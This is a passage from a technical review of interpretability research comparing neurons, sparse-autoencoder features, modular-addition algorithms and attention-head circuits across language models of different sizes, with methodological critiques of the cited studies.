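The universal neurons are the best candidates to look for in networks of other sizes. They are usually easy to interpret. Some respond to a single letter, others to a comma just before the current token or to medical text. They also tend to activate rarely but strongly.

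The roles neurons play at each depth appear to vary less between networks than the individual neurons do. Gurnee and colleagues used each neuron's output weights to estimate which tokens it makes more or less likely. From about halfway through GPT-2 medium, neurons that promote a related set of tokens, such as years, became more common. Near the end, neurons that suppress such a set predominated. This pattern appeared in all five seeds and, largely unchanged, in five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

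### Extracting and matching features

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, and superposition is one suspected cause. Researchers therefore look for features that are directions in activation space, most often with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). This is a small network trained on the activations of one layer. It converts an activation vector *x* into a longer list *f*, then reconstructs *x* from it:

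*f* = σ(*xW*ₑ + *b*ₑ)

*x̂* = *fW*_d + *b*_d

Here σ is a function such as ReLU. Training reduces the difference between *x* and *x̂* while keeping most entries of *f* at zero, for example by zeroing all but the *k* largest. Each entry of *f* is the activation of one feature, and the corresponding row of *W*_d is that feature's direction. The researcher chooses the number of entries, called the dictionary size.

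Researchers can match SAE features between two models by correlating their activations, as with neurons. This requires the models to divide text into the same tokens. Researchers can also use a stitching map to convert a feature's direction from one model to the other. For instance, a 768 × 1,024 matrix turns a direction in GPT-2 small into one in GPT-2 medium.

*Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) introduced the crosscoder, which avoids the matching step by learning one dictionary for both models. Each feature has a single activation but two directions, one in each model, and these can have different lengths. If the length is close to zero in one model, the feature belongs mainly to the other.

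Crosscoders can exaggerate how much two models share. According to *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026), features strictly exclusive to one model almost never occur because training favors features that help reconstruct both. The paper addresses this by reserving part of the dictionary for each model. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) found that some supposedly shared features pointed in opposite directions in the two models. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues report in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (2025) that the features identified as exclusive are also hard to use, because they tend to be active often and mix several meanings. Without a correction for the bias toward shared features, a crosscoder's count of features shared between a small and a large model is therefore weak evidence.

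SAEs also vary between training runs on the same network. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained nine SAEs on one layer of Pythia 160M, changing only the seed. Some features appeared in only one of the nine, and the number of such features fell slowly as more seeds were added. The most frequently active features tended to appear in all nine.

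*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found that the features that recur between seeds account for most of the reconstruction and prediction. The other features differ individually but lie in subspaces that recur. Li and colleagues had already seen this in image networks, which shared small subspaces but not the individual units that spanned them. Comparing SAE features across network sizes therefore requires two baselines: a second SAE trained on the same network, and an SAE trained on a copy of that network with a different seed.

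### Controlling the dictionary size

The number of features an SAE finds depends on its dictionary size as well as on the network. Dictionary size becomes a confound when researchers set it as a multiple of the network's width.

Suppose that networks of width 512 and 1,024 represent the same 30,000 features, and that a researcher trains an SAE on each with 16 dictionary entries per unit of width, giving 8,192 and 16,384 entries. If each SAE finds the most common features first, half of the features found in the wide network will not be found in the narrow one. The researcher might wrongly conclude that the extra width had added 8,192 features.

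Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, give evidence that SAEs find common features first. They trained SAEs with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries on two models that convert text into vectors, and many features of the small SAEs recurred in every larger one. Researchers have usually thought that features are unstable and split into narrower ones as the dictionary grows. Both views imply that a larger dictionary changes which features a researcher finds.

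*ScopeSAE* (2026) reports 433 interpretable features in a Qwen 2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters and 14,022 in Llama 3.1 8B, or 32 times as many features for 16 times the parameters. These raw counts are hard to interpret because the method allows more active features per token in wider models, and the two models come from different families.

Using dictionaries of the same size is a better default, but if the wider network represents more features, its dictionary will cover a smaller share of them. The safest design is to train dictionaries of several sizes on each network and compare the results across the whole range, with equal training data and the same number of active features per token.

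### Features in smaller and larger models

In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) kept dictionary sizes equal in their main comparisons across model size, using 32,768 entries for Pythia 70M and 160M, and 16,384 for the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. They paired each feature with the most correlated feature in the other model, then discarded pairs that responded to punctuation or padding, had no top tokens in common, or included a feature that was also in another pair. Typically about 20 per cent of pairs remained.

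The researchers then tested whether the paired features were arranged similarly in the two models by comparing the features' directions instead of the layers' responses to inputs. SVCCA, a version of CCA that first drops low-variance directions, gave a similarity of 0.70 between layer 11 of the smaller Gemma model and layer 21 of the larger one, compared with 0.009 for random pairings. A stricter score, which compares the distances between features, was only 0.195, though random pairings scored almost zero. The best matches were between middle layers at roughly the same relative depth.

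Groups of features with related meanings often matched well. The table compares layer 3 of Pythia 70M with layer 5 of Pythia 160M.

| Group | Features | SVCCA, matched pairs | SVCCA, shuffled pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 228 | 0.59 | 0.05 |
| Calendar | 126 | 0.65 | 0.07 |
| Countries | 32 | 0.72 | 0.14 |
| Emotions | 24 | 0.83 | 0.15 |

The shuffled scores rise as the groups get smaller, so matched scores cannot be compared directly across groups. The results also describe only the pairs that survived filtering, so they show that models of different sizes share an arrangement of some features, but not what proportion of all features they share.

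The results depended heavily on the quality of the SAEs. Comparisons using SAEs that Lan and colleagues trained on 100 million tokens kept only 2 to 4 per cent of pairs, while those using public SAEs, some trained on about 8 billion tokens, kept 20 to 30 per cent. Two of the team's own SAEs, trained on the same Pythia 70M model from different seeds, averaged only 0.376 on SVCCA for the same layer. This is well below the best scores between different models, so a poor match between sizes may come from the SAEs. Changing the dictionary size produced no clear trend, but those tests used the weaker SAEs.

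Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, moved features directly between models of different sizes. They used stitching maps, which they first tested by joining the early layers of one model to the later layers of the other. Lower losses in the table are better.

| Models | Smaller alone | Larger alone | Smaller into larger | Larger into smaller |
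|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

When given the smaller model's representation, the later layers of GPT-2 medium performed about as well as the smaller model itself. Every other combination performed clearly worse than the smaller model alone. The two models' representations therefore have much in common, but a linear map cannot fully convert one into the other.

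An SAE transferred to a larger model left up to 42 per cent of the variance unexplained. One reason is that features from GPT-2 small can span at most 768 of GPT-2 medium's 1,024 dimensions. With further training on Pythia 160M, however, a transferred SAE reached high accuracy using 30 to 50 per cent less computation than one trained from scratch, which suggests that many of its directions were already nearly right.

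Chen, Merullo and colleagues had a language model rewrite sentences with the same structure but different content, so that "I bought apples, bananas, and pears" might become a sentence about fostering animals. They called features that responded to every version structural and the rest semantic. Between the GPT-2 models, structural features transferred fairly consistently, while semantic features tended to transfer either very well or badly. They suggest that larger models may use their extra dimensions mostly for more specific meanings, but this is a guess from one pair of models that differ in depth as well as width.

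### Properties that change by degree

A feature can exist in both a smaller and a larger model but behave somewhat differently. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) found that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses a mixture of language-specific and language-independent circuits. When the researchers asked for the opposite of "small" in several languages, the same core features for smallness and oppositeness activated. The language-independent part was more prominent in Haiku than in a smaller, less capable model. According to Anthropic's summary, the share of features common to several languages was more than twice as large in Haiku.

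Some features were thus multilingual at both sizes, but the share of multilingual features in the smaller model would have been a poor estimate for the larger one. Two models are too few to establish a trend, and Anthropic has not published Haiku's depth or width. Comparing shares is safer than comparing counts, but dictionary size can still affect the shares if common features are more often multilingual than rare ones.

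*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) covers more sizes and fixes the dictionary at 16,384 entries, with 20 active per token. Its SAEs learn how long each feature's activation persists across tokens. The rank correlation between parameter count and the median feature's persistence was 0.93 across ten models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, and 0.89 among the seven Pythia models, so differences between families do not explain the trend. Larger models may track longer contexts, but the study did not test this. It also did not vary depth and width separately.

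### Groups of neurons

Networks may divide their work among neurons in a similar way even when individual neurons don't match. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) tested this in six models from four families, with 24 to 123 billion parameters, using 46 tasks in language and in formal, physical and social reasoning.

Each task consisted of pairs of prompts with different correct answers, such as "86 + 15 =" and "86 + 16 =". The researchers estimated each neuron's importance as

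(activation on the original − activation on the alternative) × gradient

The gradient measures how strongly the model's preference for the correct answer depends on that neuron. The overlap between two tasks was the number of neurons in the top 0.1 per cent for both tasks, divided by the number in the top 0.1 per cent for at least one of them. If two tasks have 1,311 neurons each and share 300, the overlap is 300/2,322, or 12.9 per cent. The overlap expected by chance is about 0.05 per cent.

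They then replaced one task's important neurons with their activations on the alternative prompts and measured the effect on other tasks.

| Model | Overlap, same domain (%) | Overlap, different domains (%) | Accuracy lost, same domain (points) | Accuracy lost, different domains (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 11.1 | 3.2 | 23.5 | 3.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 12.4 | 2.6 | 24.0 | 2.1 |
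| OLMo 2 32B | 13.9 | 2.3 | 26.4 | 2.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.7 | 3.3 | 18.2 | 2.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 14.2 | 3.5 | 25.8 | 2.3 |
| Mistral Large 123B | 12.5 | 2.9 | 23.1 | 2.7 |

The division into domains appeared in all six models, and its strength showed no clear trend with model size. From the smaller to the larger model, the ratio of same-domain to cross-domain overlap fell from 4.8 to 4.1 in Qwen and rose from 3.5 to 4.3 in Mistral. The tasks that overlap most were also similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.70. This comparison doesn't require matching neurons between models, because it uses each model's table of overlaps between the same tasks, much as CKA uses a table of similarities between the same inputs.

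The groups for different domains overlap far more than chance would predict, so they are not sharply separate modules. When Han and colleagues took the top 5 per cent of neurons instead of the top 0.1 per cent, same-domain overlap was only 1.4 times cross-domain overlap. The evidence is weakest for social reasoning, where the difference in lost accuracy was not statistically significant.

GPT-2 small, with 124 million parameters, showed only the split between language and everything else. It also failed the reasoning tasks, usually ranking the same answer higher for both prompts in a pair. Han and colleagues conclude that the finer division depends on a model's ability to solve the tasks. That is plausible, but GPT-2 small also had different training data from the other six models and no instruction tuning (further training to follow requests), which could also explain the result. The study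 includes no model between 124 million and 24 billion parameters, so it cannot show whether the finer groups appear gradually with size or only once a model can do the tasks.

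## Learned algorithms for modular addition

Modular addition, or addition on a clock face, is one of the few tasks for which researchers can write down the algorithm a network has learned and check it in thousands of networks. On a 12-hour clock, 8 hours after 7 o'clock is 3 o'clock, so 7 + 8 = 3 modulo 12. The sum *a* + *b* modulo *n* is the remainder after dividing *a* + *b* by *n*. The network receives two numbers from 0 to *n* − 1, scores every possible answer *c*, and predicts the one with the highest score. There are only *n*² pairs of inputs, so researchers can test the network on all of them.

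Each number first becomes a learned vector, its embedding. Networks often arrange these vectors in a circle, with the number *a* at the angle *wa*:

(cos *wa*, sin *wa*), where *w* = 2π*k*/*n*

The whole number *k* is the circle's frequency. On an ordinary clock, *k* is 1 and each hour takes up 30°. A network usually has several circles with different frequencies.

### The Clock and the Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small transformers on addition modulo 59 and described two ways of using these circles. Nanda and colleagues had already found the first, the Clock:

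1. Place *a* and *b* on the circle.
2. Add their angles, using cos(*wa* + *wb*) = cos *wa* cos *wb* − sin *wa* sin *wb* and the matching identity for the sine.
3. Give each answer *c* the score cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is highest when *c* is the correct sum.

On a 12-hour clock, 7 + 8 becomes 210° + 240° = 450°, which is the same direction as 90°, or 3 o'clock. Step 2 has to multiply a coordinate of *a* by a coordinate of *b*. Attention can do this because its weights depend on the tokens and multiply each head's value vectors.

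The second algorithm, the Pizza, needs no such multiplication:

1. Place *a* and *b* on the circle, as before.
2. Average the two vectors. The midpoint is cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2) times the vector (cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2), sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2)).
3. Double the midpoint's angle, using the approximation |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| ≈ cos 2*t*. ReLU units can compute absolute values, since |*x*| = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*).
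4. Give each answer the score |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)).

The midpoint of 7 and 8 lies at 225°, and doubling this angle gives 450°, which is 3 o'clock again. The midpoints of all pairs that add up to 3 lie on one line through the centre, so each answer corresponds to two opposite slices of the disc.

The Pizza algorithm fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On the clock face, 1 + 7 = 8 and 2 + 8 = 10, but both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, so the midpoint does not distinguish the two sums. With 59 numbers there are no exact opposites, but nearly opposite pairs still give weak scores. Extra circles help because a pair that is nearly opposite on one is usually not on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle of a Pizza network, its accuracy fell to 32.8 per cent. When they kept three, it was 91.4 per cent. A Clock network was still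 100 per cent accurate with three circles.

Two measures derived from the formulas distinguish the algorithms. Gradient symmetricity compares how the scores respond to small changes in the embedding of *a* and in that of *b*. The responses match in the Pizza because it uses only the average of the two embeddings, but differ in the Clock because it multiplies a change to one number by the other. Distance irrelevance is low when the score of the correct answer depends on *a* − *b*, as in the Pizza. The Pizza network had a gradient symmetricity of 99.37 per cent and a distance irrelevance of 0.17, compared with 33.36 per cent and 0.85 for the Clock network.

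### Effects of attention, width and depth

To find out what determines the algorithm, Zhong and colleagues mixed learned attention with constant attention:

*M*′ = α*M* + (1 − α)*J*

Zhong et al. (2023) trained one-layer transformers with widths from 32 to 512 and varied their attention rate, which runs from 0, where every attention weight is fixed at one, to 1, where the network uses its learned attention weights. They compared the networks that reached 100 per cent accuracy and had circular embeddings. The Pizza algorithm dominated at low attention rates and the Clock algorithm at high ones, and the switch happened at a higher attention rate in wider networks.

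Near that boundary, widening a network can therefore switch it from the Clock to the Pizza without changing its accuracy. Zhong and colleagues suggest that widening strengthens the linear layers more than attention, because the linear layers then output longer vectors while each attention weight remains a single number. Some networks fell between the two algorithms, possibly because some of their circles worked as Clocks and others as Pizzas.

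The results for depth are harder to interpret because most of the deeper networks failed a strict test for circular embeddings and so were left out of the comparison. About 34 per cent of one-layer networks passed, but only 10, 12 and 6 per cent of those with two, three and four layers did.

### One scheme for both

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that Clock and Pizza are two versions of one algorithm. They model it on the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders after division by smaller numbers that share no factors.

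Since 12 = 3 × 4, the theorem applies to adding 7 and 8 on a clock face. The two numbers leave remainders 1 and 2 when divided by 3, which add up to 0 modulo 3, so the answer must be 0, 3, 6 or 9. They leave remainders 3 and 0 when divided by 4, which add up to 3, so the answer must also be 3, 7 or 11. The only number on both lists is 3, so 7 + 8 is 3 modulo 12.

A network can do the same with waves. A wave of frequency 4 repeats every three numbers and can peak at 0, 3, 6 and 9, while one of frequency 3 repeats every four and can peak at 3, 7 and 11. If each wave has height 1, their sum is 2 at the correct answer, 3, and at most 1 at every other number.

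Because 59 is prime, no wave repeats exactly within it, but some nearly do. For example, 15 × 4 is one more than 59, so a wave of frequency 15 nearly repeats every four numbers. If it peaks at 10, it reaches 99.4 per cent of its peak value at 6 and 14. McCracken and colleagues call a set of numbers like 6, 10 and 14 an approximate coset, and the whole scheme the approximate Chinese remainder theorem.

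The Pizza network of Zhong and colleagues had circles with frequencies 3, 17 and 44, and frequency 44 gives the same cosine wave as frequency 15. That wave alone barely separates 10 from 14. But if all three waves have equal height and are added together, the correct answer scores 3 and the best wrong answer scores about 1.94.

McCracken and colleagues estimate how many frequencies a network needs by treating them as random and equally strong. With more than ln *n* frequencies, there is at least an even chance that the correct answer's score exceeds every other by about 15 per cent of the maximum score. This threshold is about 4 frequencies for *n* = 59 and 9 for *n* = 4,999. The calculation relies on approximations, and although it shows that a few frequencies are enough, it does not show that training will produce so few.

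Earlier theoretical work showed that networks with one hidden layer and no learned embeddings use every available frequency, about *n*/2, or 29 for *n* = 59. McCracken and colleagues predicted that networks with more hidden layers, or with learned embeddings, would need only about log *n* frequencies. Adding either one reduced the number to a handful, but they do not know why training leads to fewer frequencies in these networks.

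They tested the account in fully connected networks and in both kinds of transformer:

- **Number of frequencies.** It grew roughly as log *n* for moduli up to 4,999 in fully connected networks and 4,013 in transformers. The networks also grew wider with the modulus, but a separate test with 128 to about 8,000 units gave counts within the same logarithmic limit.
- **Depth.** In networks with one to four layers, they replaced the neurons' inputs with fitted waves, using ten seeds for each combination of learning rate and weight decay. Accuracy stayed at 100 per cent over a large part of the range. After the first layer, transformers needed waves in *a* + *b* as well as separate waves in *a* and *b*.
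- **Width.** A single wave fitted first-layer neurons better as width rose from 512 to 16,384.

Deeper networks used fewer frequencies but separated the correct answer from the others more clearly. The finding that the network adds waves of several frequencies therefore held across depths, but a claim about the exact number, such as five, would not have.

Counting frequencies is weak evidence for the Chinese remainder part of the account, because the estimate of log *n* comes from adding waves that peak at the correct answer, and the Clock formula also adds such waves. A preference for frequencies that divide the modulus exactly would be more specific evidence, but the results are mixed. Networks trained modulo 66 = 2 × 3 × 11 showed this preference, while fully connected networks trained modulo 91 = 7 × 13 used all frequencies about equally often over 100,000 seeds.

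McCracken and colleagues also say they have explained the non-circular embeddings. Two principal components with different frequencies trace a looping curve instead of a circle when plotted against each other. This explains the odd-looking plots but not why deeper networks failed the circularity test of Zhong and colleagues. That test scores each component separately, so a pure wave passes whatever the frequencies of the other components. The networks that failed must have had components that were not pure waves.

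### How finely to describe an algorithm

The disagreement is partly about what counts as an algorithm. Zhong and colleagues use the word for the way one circle combines *a* and *b*. McCracken and colleagues use it for the strategy of the whole network, and compare Clock and Pizza to two programs that run the same search with different data structures. In an appendix, they place their scheme at the neuroscientist David Marr's computational level, which concerns what a system computes, rather than his algorithmic level, which concerns how. Under that classification, Clock and Pizza could still be different algorithms.

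*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines two descriptions as equivalent if exactly the same networks implement both, given a set of permitted ways to map a network's internals onto a description. Changing the permitted mappings can therefore change whether two descriptions count as equivalent.

| Description | Clock and Pizza networks | How to test it |
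|---|---|---|
| Adds waves of several frequencies | Same | Replace neurons with fitted waves and measure accuracy |
| How one circle combines *a* and *b* | Different, according to Zhong and colleagues | Keep one circle and see whether nearly opposite pairs fail |
| Which frequencies and neurons it uses | Different, even between seeds | Match them across networks |

The second row is also disputed. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, analysed the same two trained networks that Zhong and colleagues used as examples. They grouped first-layer neurons by frequency and plotted each group's inputs. In both networks, two principal components explained more than 99 per cent of the variance and formed the disc of midpoints that the Pizza predicts. They conclude that the Clock does not occur naturally. They also trained hundreds of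 networks of each type and found that the two kinds of transformer had very similar first layers. In networks with up to three layers, the disc mostly appeared in the first layer, and later layers had either a disc or a circle.

This evidence is strong for the first layer, but the networks are not identical. When Zhong and colleagues kept one circle, the Pizza network failed completely at certain values of *a* − *b*, while the Clock network's accuracy did not depend on *a* − *b*. Their shared first-layer shape cannot explain that difference. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also recomputed the two older measures and found that the transformers' values overlapped but still differed significantly, especially in gradient symmetricity. Their workshop paper, *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, makes the more moderate claim that both transformers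 have Pizza-like neurons in the first layer and Clock-like interactions later.

A network's output alone cannot show whether it uses the Clock or the Pizza algorithm. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, studied transformers with constant attention, which should use the Pizza algorithm. In their main example, the Clock formula explained 98 per cent of the variance in the scores and the Pizza formula 86 per cent. The Clock formula fit better because most neurons also carried a weaker wave at twice their main frequency, which strengthened the correct answer for nearly opposite pairs. When Yip and colleagues isolated the part of the ReLU that computes absolute values, the Pizza formula explained 99 per cent and the Clock formula 85 per cent.

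They also describe in more detail how the network doubles the angle. Each neuron adds one rectangle to a sum that approximates the area under a curve. With 512 neurons, the sum was within 3 to 5 per cent of the exact area. Unlike the name "Pizza", this description implies that a wider network should have narrower rectangles and a smaller error.

A fine description is worth keeping if it predicts behaviour that a coarser one misses, such as which sums fail after damage to a circle. A coarser description gains support if the details it omits can change without affecting the result. For example, *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) reports that trained two-layer networks still answered perfectly after the researchers replaced ReLU with various other functions, so the absolute value is not essential. Squaring would also double the angle, since cos² *t* − sin² *t* = cos 2*t*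 exactly.

A coarse description can also be too easy to satisfy. McCracken and colleagues prove that wave-like neurons are active only on approximate cosets, but they acknowledge that any wave satisfies this theorem. Their empirical findings are that the neurons are wave-like and that replacing them with waves preserves accuracy.

### From the toy task to language models

Researchers have had a similar dispute about a related toy task, combining permutations. McCracken and colleagues expect approximate cosets in networks that learn other operations, partly because an earlier study found cosets in networks trained on this task. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) tested the coset explanation by calculating how much accuracy it could guarantee without running the network on every input. For 100 networks trained on permutations of five items, the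 coset explanation guaranteed 0 per cent accuracy. The paper's own explanation guaranteed an average of 50.4 per cent across all the networks and 91.7 per cent across the 55 where it held.

Parts of the toy models' solution also appear in language models. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as helices and add them with the Clock algorithm. But a model trained on general text need not develop a separate circle for each cyclic task. According to *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), Feucht and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B uses the same base-10 addition mechanism for ordinary sums and for questions such as which month comes six months after August. A researcher who expected the toy solution would have wrongly predicted that the model adds months on a 12-month circle.

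The toy networks learn a single task, often from 80 or 90 per cent of all possible inputs, so we cannot infer from them how often changing a language model's width would change the algorithm it uses. In some language model circuits, the algorithm stays the same while the components that carry it out change.

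## Circuits in language models of different size

Most comparisons of circuits across model sizes use simple tasks that even small language models can do. The best studied is indirect object identification (IOI), which involves completing sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store ..." with "Mary". Because individual attention heads differ between models, a comparison needs a standard way to find the circuit in each model and check that the circuit does the task.

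### Finding a circuit and testing it

Researchers represent the model as a graph, with a node for each attention head and each small fully connected network (MLP), and an edge wherever one component's output can reach another through the residual stream. A circuit is a small part of this graph.

Researchers search for a circuit using pairs of prompts. The clean prompt is the sentence above, and the corrupted prompt ends with "Mary gave a drink to", which makes "John" the right answer. They measure the logit difference, which is the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". In activation patching, they run the model on the clean prompt but replace one component's output with its output on the corrupted prompt. If the logit difference falls, the component matters for the task.

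Patching every edge separately takes too long in a large model, so many studies use an approximation called EAP-IG. It multiplies the change in a component's activation by the average gradient of the logit difference at several points between the two prompts. This scores all the edges at once, and the researcher keeps the highest-scoring ones.

The next step is to test whether the circuit is faithful, meaning that it reproduces the model's behaviour without the rest of the network. The model runs on the clean prompt again, but every edge outside the circuit carries activations from the corrupted prompt. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, define the score as

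faithfulness = (*m*(*C*) − *m*(∅)) / (*m*(*G*) − *m*(∅))

where *m* is the logit difference, *G* is the full model, *C* is the circuit and ∅ is the model with everything corrupted. Suppose the logit difference is 3 for the full model, −2 with everything corrupted and 2 for the circuit. The faithfulness is then (2 + 2)/(3 + 2) = 0.8.

### The same steps with different heads

The main study of circuits across sizes is by Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*. They searched for circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at checkpoints throughout training. In each case they looked for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80 per cent of the model's performance. Besides IOI, they used three tasks:

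- **Gendered pronouns:** continuing "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't" with "he".
- **Greater-than:** completing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32.
- **Subject–verb agreement:** following "The keys on the cabinet" with "are" instead of "is".

They compared the algorithm across sizes only for IOI. The general scheme has three steps:

1. Induction heads and duplicate-token heads detect that "John" has occurred twice.
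2. S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) use this to direct later heads towards "Mary".
3. Name-mover heads attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output, while copy-suppression heads lower the score of "John".

For each step, the team classified heads by what they do and measured how much of the effect came from heads of the expected types:

step score = effect of the classified heads / effect of all heads that could contribute

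The scores were generally above 50 per cent in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and above 70 per cent for the last step. The 70-million-parameter model cannot do the task. The scores also stayed steady through training once the circuit had formed.

The heads in the circuit changed during training. In Pythia 160M, head 6 of layer 4 began to copy names after about 4 billion training tokens and stopped at about 30 billion, when other heads took its place.

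Unlike the larger models' circuits, the 160M circuit had no duplicate-token heads. Copy-suppression heads helped with the task in Pythia, but in the original study of GPT-2 small they made the right answer less likely.

This is good evidence that the broad algorithm recurs across model sizes, but the scores do not rule out differences. At a score of 50 per cent, unclassified heads produce half the effect, and those heads could work differently in larger models. The criterion for the first step is also loose because a head could qualify with an above-average induction or duplicate-token score, though the team also inspected attention patterns. Tigges and colleagues note that they studied one model family, and that harder tasks may allow a greater variety of algorithms.

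### Do larger models need larger circuits?

Tigges and colleagues also found that larger models tended to have larger circuits. The correlation between a model's parameter count and the number of nodes in its circuit was 0.72 for both IOI and subject–verb agreement, 0.9 for greater-than and 0.6 for gendered pronouns. They suggest that larger models spread each role over more heads.

A simpler explanation is that larger models have more heads to include. Across the six Pythia models from 70M to 2.8B, the total number of heads, as listed in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025), correlates at 0.90 with parameter count. If every circuit contained the same fraction of its model's heads, circuit size would correlate with model size at least as strongly as Tigges and colleagues observed. With only six models, a correlation must exceed 0.81 to be significant at the 5 per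 cent level, and only the correlation for the greater-than task does.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) provides figures that help separate the two explanations. In its copying task, the model sees a sequence such as A B C D, then some unrelated words, then A B C, and has to predict D. The search method, ACDC, removes an edge if doing so changes the model's output by less than a set threshold. The circuit sizes below are calculated from the average fractions of edges that ACDC kept.

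| Pythia model | Heads | Possible edges | Edges in the circuit | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 48 | 1,324 | about 410 | 30.9 |
| 160M | 144 | 11,467 | about 1,410 | 12.3 |
| 410M | 384 | 80,581 | about 3,550 | 4.4 |
| 1B | 128 | 10,009 | about 910 | 9.1 |
| 1.4B | 384 | 80,581 | about 2,260 | 2.8 |

The 1B model is the most informative because it has more parameters than the 410M model but only a third as many heads. Its circuit has about a quarter as many edges, as expected if circuit size follows the number of parts. However, its threshold was two steps looser, and a single step changed circuit size by a factor of two to three, so the threshold alone could explain the difference.

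Two pairs of models had the same threshold. From 70M to 1B, the number of possible edges rose 7.6-fold and the circuit grew 2.2-fold. From 160M to 1.4B, the number of possible edges rose 7.0-fold and the circuit grew 1.6-fold. The larger models' circuits therefore had more edges but made up a smaller share of the possible edges. The larger model's circuit was less faithful in both pairs, so equally faithful circuits might differ more in size. A claim that circuits grow with scale should be supported by both the edge count and the share, measured at equal faithfulness.

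### Five ways in which circuits can correspond

Whether two models have "the same circuit" depends on what has to match. Trott proposes five kinds of correspondence, and the Pythia results differ from one kind to another.

| Correspondence | What the two circuits share | Evidence from Pythia |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Components that do the same jobs | Name-mover and S-inhibition heads in the IOI circuits from 160M to 2.8B |
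| Developmental | The point in training at which they form | Name-mover heads appear after 2 to 8 billion tokens |
| Positional | The same layers, or the same relative depth | The most important IOI head is in layer 8 of 12, 12 of 24 and 16 of 32 |
| Relational | The same connections between components | S-inhibition heads feed name-mover heads, but the 160M model lacks duplicate-token heads |
| Configurational | The same region or geometric arrangement in the space of weights or activations | Not tested for these circuits |

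Venkatesh found the positions through ablations in the 160M, 1.4B and 6.9B models. The positions are more consistent across sizes when measured by relative depth than by layer number, but there is only one network of each size.

In Trott's own experiment, heads that attend to the immediately preceding token formed at similar points in training across seeds and sizes, but their location in the network was much less consistent. Trott tracked the highest average attention that any head gave to that token throughout training in each of 36 networks, which had 14 to 410 million parameters. A single curve fitted to all the networks explained 95 per cent of the variance. The measurements over training had an average correlation of 0.99 between networks of the same size and 0.95 between networks of different sizes.

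The high correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because any two curves that stay low, rise at about the same time and then level off will correlate strongly. Trott also found that these heads appear slightly earlier in larger models and reach a higher peak. Part of the difference in peaks may come from choosing the best head in each network, since the best of 384 heads will tend to score higher than the best of 48. As Trott acknowledges, the experiment measured only where heads attend, not whether the model's predictions depend on those heads.

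### Abilities that small models lack

Some circuits cannot be compared across sizes because small models cannot do the task. In an early example, *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied how Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters, picks the letter of the right answer in a multiple-choice test. On the standard version of the test, the 70B model chose the right letter 68 per cent of the time. Chinchilla models with 1 and 7 billion parameters scored 25 and 26 per cent, about chance.

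Methods developed on small models still worked on Chinchilla. Of its 5,200 heads and MLPs, 45 accounted for 80 per cent of the total positive direct effect on the correct letter's score. Some of the heads attended to the correct letter and copied it to the output. They seemed to find it partly through a feature for "the Nth item in a list", but that feature only partly explained their behaviour when researchers replaced A, B, C and D with random letters.

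The study therefore showed that circuit analysis was feasible in a much larger model, but it did not show that a finding from a small model held there. Even when the task is the same, the evidence can be weaker for larger models. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) gave strong evidence from ablations that induction heads are responsible for most learning from a prompt in small models without MLPs, but its evidence for large models was mainly correlational.

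### Pythia and Qwen 2.5

Venkatesh credits Qwen 2.5's concentrated circuits to its attention heads sharing the weights that compute keys and values, and argues that the design of a model's attention matters more than its size. A head compares the current token's query with each available token's key to set how much that token's value contributes to the head's output. In Pythia, every head has its own keys and values, while in Qwen 2.5, groups of six or seven heads share them.

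Venkatesh ablated heads in order of importance until performance fell by 80 per cent, and counted how many heads this took. For factual recall, the prompts were questions or unfinished statements about facts such as the capital of France. The table uses facts that all three models in a family answered correctly.

| Model | IOI | Induction | Factual recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 5 | More than 20 (cannot do the task) | 135 |
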